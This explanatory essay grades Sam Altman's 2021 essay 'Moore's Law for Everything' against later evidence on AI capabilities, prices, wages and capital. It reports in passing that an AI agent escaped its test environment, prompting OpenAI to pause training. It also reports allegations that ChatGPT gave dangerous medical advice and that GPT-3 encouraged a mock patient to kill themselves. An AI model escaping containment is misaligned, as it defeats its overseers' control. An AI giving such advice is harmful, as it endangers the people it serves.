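# Sam Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021): its forecasts and how they have fared

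## The essay's argument and which of its claims can be scored

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, published the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* on March 16, 2021. In it he forecast what AI would do within five years, within ten years and in the decades after that. He argued that AI would make goods much cheaper and shift power from labor to capital, meaning from people who live on wages to owners of income-earning assets, chiefly companies and land. He also proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen. The five-year forecasts came due in March 2026 and the ten-year forecasts come due in March 2031, but most of the economic claims have no date.

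### Altman, OpenAI and Moore's law

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and became its chief executive in 2019, the year he left the presidency of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. OpenAI's main product in early 2021 was GPT-3, a language model. Such a program learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can then write its own. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Users could give it a new task by typing instructions or a few examples, without retraining it, though it still did poorly on some tests.

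By the month the essay was published, developers had built more than 300 applications on GPT-3, and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). The applications that OpenAI highlighted summarized customer feedback, answered search queries and voiced a character in an interactive story. The company listed healthcare among the fields where it hoped developers would build next. Altman called the AI systems of the day "still primitive".

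Altman took his title from Moore's law, the observation that computer chips became about twice as powerful for the same price roughly every two years. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. The law describes a trend in manufacturing, not a law of nature. It implies that the price of a fixed amount of computing power halves every two years, which is a fall of about 29% a year, or 32-fold in a decade. If the same rate applied to everything, a $400,000 house would cost $12,500 ten years later.

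### The chain of premises

Altman's essay has five parts. "The AI Revolution", "Moore's Law for Everything" and "Capitalism for Everyone" contain the main argument, and "Implementation and Troubleshooting" and "Shifting to the New System" cover the fund and how to introduce it.

Altman's argument begins with a forecast that software that can think and learn will do more and more of the work people now do, and that progress will speed up because smart machines will help people make smarter ones. He supports this mostly by extrapolation, comparing the present with the world 15, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 years earlier and reading the sequence as an exponential curve. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call this kind of reasoning the outside view: the forecaster collects examples and claims that they all follow one underlying trend. It may give the direction of change, but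 no one can tell from a curve that runs from the invention of farming to the smartphone whether software will review contracts by 2026 or by 2046.

The only support for the essay's dates, then, is Altman's closeness to the technology, which is weak support judging by past predictions. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human thinking, and found that the experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. But those predictions were about human-level AI, which they most often placed 15 to 25 years away. The finding counts less against Altman's forecast that AI would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, because those tasks are narrower and much closer to what OpenAI was already building.

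Altman next makes a conditional forecast about wages. He writes that once "sufficiently powerful AI" joins the workforce, the price of many kinds of labor will fall toward zero. He doesn't state the mechanism, but it is presumably competition, since an employer will not pay a person much more than the cost of software that does the same job equally well.

Altman then argues that cheap labor will make goods cheap, because labor is "the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain". If wages were 60% of a product's cost and labor became free, the price would fall by 60% and then stop falling unless materials, energy and machines also got cheaper. Altman says their cost is largely labor too, further up the supply chain. His example is a house that robots, themselves made by other robots, build on "land you already own" with solar power and materials mined on the spot. The example leaves out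 the cost of land, whose supply is fixed and whose price Altman elsewhere expects to rise.

The economist William Gale raised another difficulty, known as Baumol's cost disease, in *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the transcript of a seminar on the essay organized by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Services that depend on human time grow more expensive relative to everything else, because their productivity hardly rises while wages in the wider economy do. Gale said that a haircut takes as long as it did 300 years ago, and that healthcare and education also involve a lot of labor and human contact. Altman had named the same two sectors, along with housing, as places where American costs had gone up. The two positions differ on whether AI can supply the labor in those services. Altman pictures AI doctors and AI teachers, and much of Gale's objection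 would no longer apply if patients and students accepted them, but it would still hold if people insisted on a human being.

Altman also forecasts that the two dominant sources of wealth will be companies, particularly those that use AI, and land. Land would be valuable because it is scarce. The case for companies is less obvious, since competition that drives prices down to cost would also squeeze profits. At the seminar, Andrew Trask asked Altman whether a fully automated corporation would charge for its products at all. Altman replied that people would still pay extra for status, exclusivity and good engineering. That explains why some companies would stay profitable, but hardly why companies as a whole would hold most of the wealth.

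Altman also warns that if public policy does not adapt, most people will end up worse off than they were in 2021. This seems to conflict with his remark that falling prices make everyone wealthier. Both can be true only if wages fall faster than prices. A worker whose pay drops by 80% while prices drop by 50% can buy only 40% of what she could before. Altman does not say this, but his warning depends on it, so cheaper goods alone would not show that workers had gained.

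The argument's last step is to recommend taxing capital instead of labor and making every citizen an owner. This recommendation rests partly on value judgments that evidence about AI cannot settle. Altman holds that it is fair for everyone to have a reasonable chance at the life they want, that some inequality is acceptable and even "critical", and that people should decide for themselves how to spend their share. The recommendation also rests on factual claims, such as his claim that people who own shares will want companies to do well. Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner, but he also listed other remedies, including wage subsidies and a consumption tax combined with a universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). Someone could accept all of Altman's forecasts and still prefer one of those remedies.

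Altman told the seminar that his technological predictions were perhaps "better than average", but that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

### Sorting the claims

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions that name a date from scenarios (if one thing happens, another will follow) and plans (if someone carries out a course of action, it will reach its goal). The essay contains all three, often within a few lines of each other. It also contains figures that Altman assumes for the sake of a calculation, as well as hopes, and both are easy to mistake for forecasts.

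| Kind of claim | Claim | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | Programs that can think will read legal documents | By March 2026 |
| Dated forecast | They will give medical advice | By March 2026 |
| Dated forecast | They will do assembly-line work | By March 2031 |
| Dated forecast | They will "maybe even become companions" | By March 2031 |
| Dated forecast, open-ended | They will do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries | In the decades after 2031 |
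| Conditional forecast | The price of many kinds of labor will fall toward zero | Once sufficiently powerful AI joins the workforce |
| Conditional forecast | Economic growth will be extremely rapid | Once AI starts to arrive |
| Conditional forecast | Most people will end up worse off than in 2021 | If public policy does not adapt |
| Planning assumption | The value of US companies, about $50 trillion, will at least double | By March 2031 |
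| Planning assumption | The value of private US land, about $30 trillion, will roughly double | By March 2031 |
| Hope | Everything will halve in price every two years | "For decades", with no starting date |
| Proposal | The American Equity Fund | Needs legislation |

Altman bases his estimate of what the fund could pay out on the planning assumptions, each of which he introduces with the word "assume". Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, which he describes as the average for American companies over the past century and somewhat faster than the historical rate for land. Both figures can be checked in 2031. Errors in them would make the estimate less reliable, but the company figure in particular has little to do with whether he was right about AI.

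The halving of prices is the essay's most famous idea, but it would be unfair to score it as a dated forecast. Altman introduces it with "Imagine a world where" and calls it a "rallying cry". He adds that technology can deliver it and in some cases already has, but he never says that it will happen or when it would start. At the seminar a year later, he made a narrower claim more firmly. He said the "cost of intelligence", meaning the price of completing a task that takes a lot of thinking, "will fall by half every two years", or every 18 months. That forecast can be tested against the price of AI, but it doesn't cover food or houses. Gale did not take the broader idea literally. He said that if productivity doubled every four years in half of the economy, Altman would claim victory, and the change would still be massive.

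### Verdicts and the choices behind them

Each claim that one can score gets one of five verdicts:

- Met: the claim came true, on a fair reading of its words, by its deadline.
- Partly met: the direction was right, but some specific condition in the wording failed.
- Not met: the deadline passed first. A claim that comes true late belongs here.
- Pending: the deadline or the condition has not yet arrived.
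- Too vague to score: no evidence could settle the matter, because the wording fits too many outcomes.

The first three verdicts follow the practice of the State of AI Report, an annual survey that publicly grades its own forecasts. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. A year later it recorded a miss, and it kept that verdict even though the prediction came true afterward. By the same rule, nothing that happened after March 16, 2026 counts toward a five-year forecast. The scale needs the other two verdicts because Altman, unlike the report, did not write his predictions to be checked within a year. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a volunteer exercise on 105 predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, set a precedent by letting assessors answer "cannot decide".

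The volunteers were also told to ignore how trivial a prediction was. That rule would make Altman's five-year forecasts worthless, because in the weakest sense both were already true when he wrote them. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reports an early 2020 test of 22 symptom checkers, apps and websites that advise people how urgently they need care. On 45 written cases, the median checker gave the right advice 55.8% of the time, slightly less than in 2015. Software was also already searching contracts. In the month of the essay, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) released *CUAD*, a collection of contracts in which legal experts had made more than 13,000 annotations marking the passages a lawyer ought to look at. They tested whether language models could find the same passages, and described the performance as "nascent".

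The fairest reading of "will read legal documents" is that general-purpose AI does the task competently and people use it for that purpose in ordinary life. Merely producing some output about a contract would be too weak a test, and requiring lawyers and courts to trust the software unchecked would be too strong. Altman wrote nothing about trust or supervision, and Armstrong and Sotala advise anyone who turns a loose prediction into a testable one neither to weaken nor to strengthen it. Whether professionals may rely on the software without checking is worth knowing, but it does not decide the verdict. The same standard applies to medical advice. "Programs that can think" raises a separate problem, which one can avoid by judging only what the software does.

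"The next decade" could mean the ten years from publication, the 2020s, or the ten years after the first five, which would push the deadline to 2036. Altman's usage favors the first reading, because in working out the fund's payments he assumes growth "over the next decade" and then gives the result for "a decade from now". The deadline is therefore March 16, 2031, and "the decades after that" begin then. A capability that arrives early counts as met, with its date noted, since arriving early shows only that the timetable was too cautious. Where Altman joins two claims with "and", each gets its own verdict. Because he says only "maybe" about companions, their failure to appear would count little against him, though he could fairly take credit if they did.

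Conditional forecasts are the hardest to score fairly, because a defender can always reply that the condition has not been met. If wages hold up, for example, the defender can say that AI is not yet "sufficiently powerful". We can test the forecast only if we judge the condition separately from the result, by what AI systems can do and how widely people use them. The growth forecast is easier to prove wrong than the wage forecast, because its condition, "once AI starts to arrive", is easier to meet. Altman gives no number for "extremely rapid" growth. The closest he comes is his remark that the American economy took 13 years to grow by 50% to its 2019 level, or about 3.2% a year. That rate matches GDP growth before adjusting for inflation, so a fair test has to use growth after inflation, since high inflation alone could push the unadjusted figure above 3.2%.

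## What Altman said AI would do in five years, in ten, and later

Altman made his capability forecasts in three sentences, one for each stage. He named tasks but did not say how well programs would do them. The forecasts could mean only that some system would do each task, or, more strongly, that it would do so reliably and people would depend on it. The scoring standard above, competent work in ordinary use, lies between these two readings.

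### Five years: legal documents and medical advice

Lawyers were using general-purpose language models to read documents well before March 2026. In the *2025 Generative AI in Professional Services Report* by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, 26% of legal organizations said they were using generative AI, up from 14% a year earlier. The testing company Vals AI gave four AI products and a group of lawyers the same work for its *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025). Harvey, an assistant built on general-purpose language models, scored 94.8% on answering questions about documents, well above the lawyers. The lawyers did better at redlining, or marking up changes to a contract.

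The tools did worse when they had to find the law themselves. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Between 17% and 33% of the answers were false or cited a source that did not support them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. By November 2025 a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases involving AI-invented material.

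Those cases rule out the strong reading of the forecast, since a lawyer who relies on the software without checking its work risks a fine. They are weaker evidence against what Altman wrote, which was that programs would *read* legal documents. Inventing a precedent is a failure of research and drafting, and programs read best when they are given the document. The forecast has been met.

Medical advice is a harder case, although far more people use AI for it. When OpenAI launched a health version of its chatbot in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The benefit to them is less clear. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios describing a patient's symptoms and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about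 it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine.

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Accuracy was lost in the conversation, where participants often left out important symptoms and did not always pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. The models' 56.3% was also only slightly above the median symptom checker's 55.8% in 2020, though the cases were different.

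The models in that trial dated from 2024, and the people using them had no medical training. Models have done better at advising professionals. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Clinicians whose software checked their decisions with a language model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. That is competent medical advice in ordinary use, so this forecast is met too, though much of the advice people receive may do them little good.

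Some of ChatGPT's advice may do harm. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. No court has ruled on the claims, which came after the five-year deadline. They bear on whether anyone should rely on ChatGPT's advice, and they assume that it gives such advice.

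On the weak reading, these forecasts were not bold at all in March 2021, since software that read legal documents and software that gave medical advice already existed. But GPT-3 was a long way from doing either job competently. It could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, fewer than many contracts contain. It got 43.9% right on the 57-subject multiple-choice test described in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), where guessing would earn 25%, and it did little better than guessing on law. When the French health company Nabla tried it as a medical chatbot in October 2020, it encouraged a mock patient to kill themselves.

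Other forecasters also failed to predict rapid improvement. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters estimate how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected a score of 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). Altman therefore deserves credit for his five-year forecasts, even though he worded them so loosely that they could hardly have been wrong.

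### Ten years: assembly lines and companions

Robots had already been doing assembly-line work for sixty years when Altman forecast in 2021 that AI would do it. General Motors installed the first industrial robot, Unimate, at a New Jersey plant in 1961, and the International Federation of Robotics counted about 3 million in the world's factories in 2020. Most of these machines repeat movements that an engineer has programmed for one job. Altman was writing about "computer programs that can think", so the forecast is new only if it refers to robots run by general, learned models. These models turn camera images and an instruction into movements, and can pick up a different job without an engineer reprogramming each motion.

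Such robots have reached factories in small numbers. The American company Figure ran its humanoid robots for about eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025), Figure reported that they had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in over 1,250 hours. That is about 72 parts an hour, on a single repetitive task that a conventional robot could probably also do. For comparison, factories installed 542,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

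Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026 that its humanoid robot Atlas would start sorting parts at its Georgia car plant in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030. If Hyundai keeps to that schedule, it will meet Altman's deadline of March 2031 with about a year to spare. The forecast is still pending, and of those he dated, it is the most likely to be close.

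Companions came much sooner. Here too a weak version existed when he wrote, as the companion app Replika dates from 2017. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers conducted in spring 2025, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, including conversation practice, emotional support and friendship.

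The share looks far smaller on a general chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a large sample of messages and put 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role play. But ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so even 2% of messages is a great many conversations, and people who want a companion may well use an app designed for it. Altman had said only "maybe", and his forecast has been met almost six years early.

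### Scientific discoveries

Altman placed new scientific discoveries in the last stage, which begins in 2031. He seems to have meant discoveries that general systems make on their own. As with the other tasks, AI was already doing this in a narrower sense. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized tool that answers one kind of question, had predicted the shapes of proteins accurately enough to transform that part of biology.

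That happened in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than that, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

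In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the day after its release. Alpöge guided the approach, at least until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the discovery was joint, with Claude doing a large part of the work.

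Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Altman's forecast was also too late, but by less. His last stage begins in March 2031, a little over four years after the proof.

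Mathematics may make AI look better at science than it is, because a computer can check a proof without any experiment. But *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest public model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Medical results take longer because drugs must be tested on patients. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a lung drug created with generative AI, to the first patient in a 52-week trial that will enrol 320 people. In the interview described there, Altman conceded that experts disagree widely about how far AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data scarce. However, his forecast of discoveries didn't name a field, so as worded it has been met earlier than he predicted.

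### "Almost everything"

In the same sentence, Altman writes that programs will do "almost everything". The Remote Labor Index tests this fairly directly for work done at a computer. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

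A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is very large, but the best model still falls short on most of the projects. The research group Epoch AI found something similar when it tested AI on its own work. One of its researchers tried to automate his job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. Epoch then assembled a set of tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives Fable 5.2 an average of 82% in the November 2026 round. Yet none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. They tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered.

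Both tests leave out everything that requires a body or a personal relationship. The definition of artificial general intelligence that Mollick (2026) adopts in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* leaves these out too, since it requires only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it, but notes that in most jobs using a computer is one task among many. In late 2025 Altman gave a more modest figure, telling the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. The forecast that AI will do "almost everything" is pending and will remain so for a long time, because Altman gave that stage no end date.

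### Smart machines that help make smarter ones

Altman wrote that a "recursive loop of innovation" would speed up the process, as smart machines helped people make smarter ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces this idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Altman's version is milder because people are still involved in making the machines.

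The best evidence on the milder version comes from the evaluation group METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, without AI the scores would have risen roughly 1.2 times as fast as before.

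These numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index also covers well-specified tasks, on which AI does best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

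Salvaggio points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock-market launch, when a story of accelerating progress would have suited the company. That is a fair reason for caution, but METR did not simply endorse Anthropic's account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. Altman gave no date or rate for his loop, so only its direction can be checked, and he was probably right about that at one leading company.

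### The order of the stages and the new timetable

Altman expected AI to handle paperwork and give advice first, then do factory work and perhaps become a companion, then make discoveries. The first stage did come first, but the later ones did not follow in order. AI companions arrived during the first five years, and AI was proving famous conjectures while humanoid robots were still loading sheet metal. A likely reason is that a language model can learn mathematics from text and practice on problems a computer can check, whereas a robot has to learn from physical experience, which is slow and expensive to collect.

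In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, Altman reversed his earlier order by putting discovery ahead of robots. He wrote that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that robots able to do "tasks in the real world" may follow in 2027. In 2021 he had placed discovery some time after 2031. The post also listed agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, for 2025, but they had already arrived, so this was more a report than a forecast.

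The 2026 forecast has been met, since Erdős's conjecture was disproved in May. The forecast about robots predicts very little because its wording is so loose. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called the timetable bold except for the word "may". The phrase "tasks in the real world" is just as loose, because Figure's robots were already working in the BMW plant in 2025.

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. AI experts underestimated progress, and the public and professional forecasters underestimated it even more. Todd reckons that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. The 2021 essay does not fit that pattern, because Altman expected AI companions and scientific discoveries by AI later than they came.

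Altman has been less consistent about the singularity, the point at which AI changes things faster than people can follow. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be "hugely positive". *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) disputes this remark. By December he was saying that we are "on the eve of the singularity". No one can score his forecast, because he has moved the singularity both closer and further away.

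### From "unstoppable" to a call for limits

In 2021, Altman wrote that "this technological revolution is unstoppable". On November 30, 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than give up human control. A week later, on a podcast run by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Altman discussed AI that improves itself without human help. Sanders quotes him as saying his confidence that one could "push the button" on this without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". Altman also said there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it goes. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, who called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist",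 came to this conclusion with regret.

The 2021 essay treats the pace of the AI revolution as a given to which policy must adapt, and all its proposals concern how to share the proceeds. By 2026 Altman was treating the pace as something people can choose. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a revolution can be impossible to stop and still possible to slow down, and Altman continues to say that building smarter AI is imperative.

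Recent events give that some support. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its test environment. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both delays are voluntary and measured in weeks. OpenAI said its pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind. This competitive pressure is the best argument for "unstoppable".

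In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit in their proposal should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Altman does not expect the limits to be permanent, "because I think people will get smarter".

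## Falling prices and the shift of income from labor to capital

Altman's main example of how cheap labor would make goods cheap is a robot-built house that would cost little more than renting the robots. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he extended the idea to the whole supply chain, imagining robots that mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots.

### What a house is made of

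Construction made up about 64% of the price of a typical new American house and the finished lot about 14%, according to *Cost of Constructing a Home* (2025), from the National Association of Home Builders, a trade group. The rest was mostly profit, overheads and sales commission. If wages on the building site were 40% of the construction cost, replacing those workers with robots that cost nothing would cut the price by about a quarter. Builders would still need permits and face other regulatory costs. The association, which lobbies for lighter rules, estimated in 2021 that regulation accounted for 24% of the price of a new house.

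Windows and concrete also take labor to make, but across American business, workers receive only about 54% of the value of what companies produce. If all of that labor became free and the owners of everything else charged what they charge now, prices would fall by a little over half. "Moore's law for everything" requires prices to keep halving every two years. With no wages left to cut, the later halvings would have to come from cheaper machines, materials, energy and land, or from lower profits.

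Robots that build robots might make machines cheaper, but it is hard to see why the prices of other goods, such as housing and food, would fall the way computer chip prices did. Chips got cheaper because engineers kept shrinking transistors to fit more of them on the same area of silicon, and homes and meals can't be shrunk in the same way.

Land is the biggest difficulty, even on the essay's own figures. Altman assumes that land will double in value by 2031, because he expects investors to bid up one of the few finite assets once they understand what AI will do. A $400,000 house might sit on a plot worth $100,000. If the cost of the building halves every two years for a decade, it falls from $300,000 to about $9,400, but the plot now costs $200,000. The buyer pays about $209,000, which is a big saving but far more than the $12,500 they would pay if the price of land halved at the same rate.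 In an expensive city, where the plot might be worth $240,000 of the $400,000, the total would rise to $485,000.

Altman's 2021 example of a robot-built house leaves out the cost of land. In *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025, he wrote that many goods would eventually become dramatically cheaper, while the price of luxury goods and of a few limited resources such as land "may rise even more dramatically". This forecast is more believable than the 2021 one, but it implies a worse outcome for renters.

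### Prices since March 2021

If prices had halved every two years after the essay appeared in March 2021, goods that cost $100 then would have cost $17.68 in March 2026. They actually cost about $124.70, based on the official consumer price index, which rose from 264.877 to 330.213 over those five years, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics release reprinted by The Pine Tree. Prices have kept rising since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* measures the increase from October 2021, when prices were already 4.4% above their March 2021 level, so the total rise from the essay's publication to October 2026 was about 27%.

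The prices of the things Altman wanted to make cheap have risen along with prices in general. In the year to May 2026, the cost of shelter rose 3.4%, medical care 2.6% and clothing 4.8%, according to official figures in Trade Only Today (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that food prices rose 0.5% in October alone. Medical goods, mainly drugs, got slightly cheaper every month from April to September, but drugs designed by generative AI cannot be the reason, since rentosertib, one such drug, entered its last stage of trials only in September.

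Education is a partial exception. According to the College Board's survey of American colleges, average in-state tuition at public four-year universities rose about 13% between the 2020–21 and 2025–26 school years, well below inflation, so it fell in real terms. But public universities were not replacing lecturers with AI on any scale in those years, and many had frozen tuition during the pandemic.

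Dollar prices are an imperfect test of the forecast, because the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, aims for inflation of 2% a year. If AI began to pull the general price level down, the bank would cut interest rates to push it back up, so prices could keep rising even if AI made goods abundant. (In 2026 the bank was instead worried about inflation and raised rates in September, as Cameron (2026) notes in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*.) A better test is how much an hour of work will buy. Average hourly pay in American companies rose from about $30 in March 2021 to about $37 at the end of 2025, or 23%, while prices rose by 22%. An hour's work bought almost exactly what it had before, so by this measure too, "Moore's law for everything" has not begun.

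### The price of AI itself

The price of AI, by contrast, has fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

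Altman's own figures also show a steep fall in cost. In *Three Observations*, which PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing* quotes, he put the fall at about tenfold a year and called it "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law. In March 2026, he said that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had dropped about 1,000-fold since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, about 16 months earlier, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. His narrower forecast from the 2022 seminar, that the cost of intelligence would halve every 18 months to two years, has so far proved far too cautious.

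None of this has lowered prices in shops, partly because most companies don't keep paying for a fixed level of ability. They move to better models and use them for longer tasks, so their bills rise. Schneid (2026), in *Sam Altman Says AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ He Once Predicted Probably Won’t Happen*, reports that Uber spent its 2026 budget for the coding assistant Claude Code in four months. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. His team is not typical because it develops AI, but for such users AI is not yet a cheap substitute for labor.

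The work that AI can do is also a small part of what most goods cost to make. If a furniture maker spends 3% of its revenue on bookkeeping, contracts and customer service, and AI does all of it for free, the price of a $1,000 table can fall to $970. The rest of the price covers wood, machinery, rent, transport and physical labor. Robots have barely started to do that labor, as the record of the ten-year forecasts shows.

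AI is also pushing some costs up. Altman told the March conference that the shortage moves around, from turbines to voltage transformers to memory factories, and that he hears everywhere of a need for more skilled tradespeople. That day OpenAI announced a training partnership with the building trades unions. For now, AI is making electricians more valuable, though Altman predicted in the essay that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero. Electricity, groceries, airfares and streaming all cost more in October, according to Scripps News' *US inflation rises more than expected, raising likelihood of Fed rate hike* (2026). Altman complains that people blame data centers for higher power bills. Data centers' share of the blame varies by region, but a new one that needs as much power as a city is unlikely to make electricity cheaper for its neighbors in the short run.

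The last reason is that companies change slowly. In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had been wrong about this, because "the economy just has so much inertia". People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools the same way. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman admits it's going to take a long time* quotes him as adding that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

### Three meanings of "power will shift to capital"

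Altman's essay predicts that "even more power will shift from labor to capital". People use this phrase for at least three different things:

- The labor share is the part of a year's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits.
- Asset values are what buyers will pay today for companies and land. They depend on expected profits and rents far into the future, and on interest rates.
- Bargaining power is workers' ability to get better terms because an employer would find it costly to lose them.

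Stock prices and labor's share of income can move separately. If investors decide that a company will earn huge profits in 2035, its stock price rises at once, even though its workers still receive the same fraction of its income.

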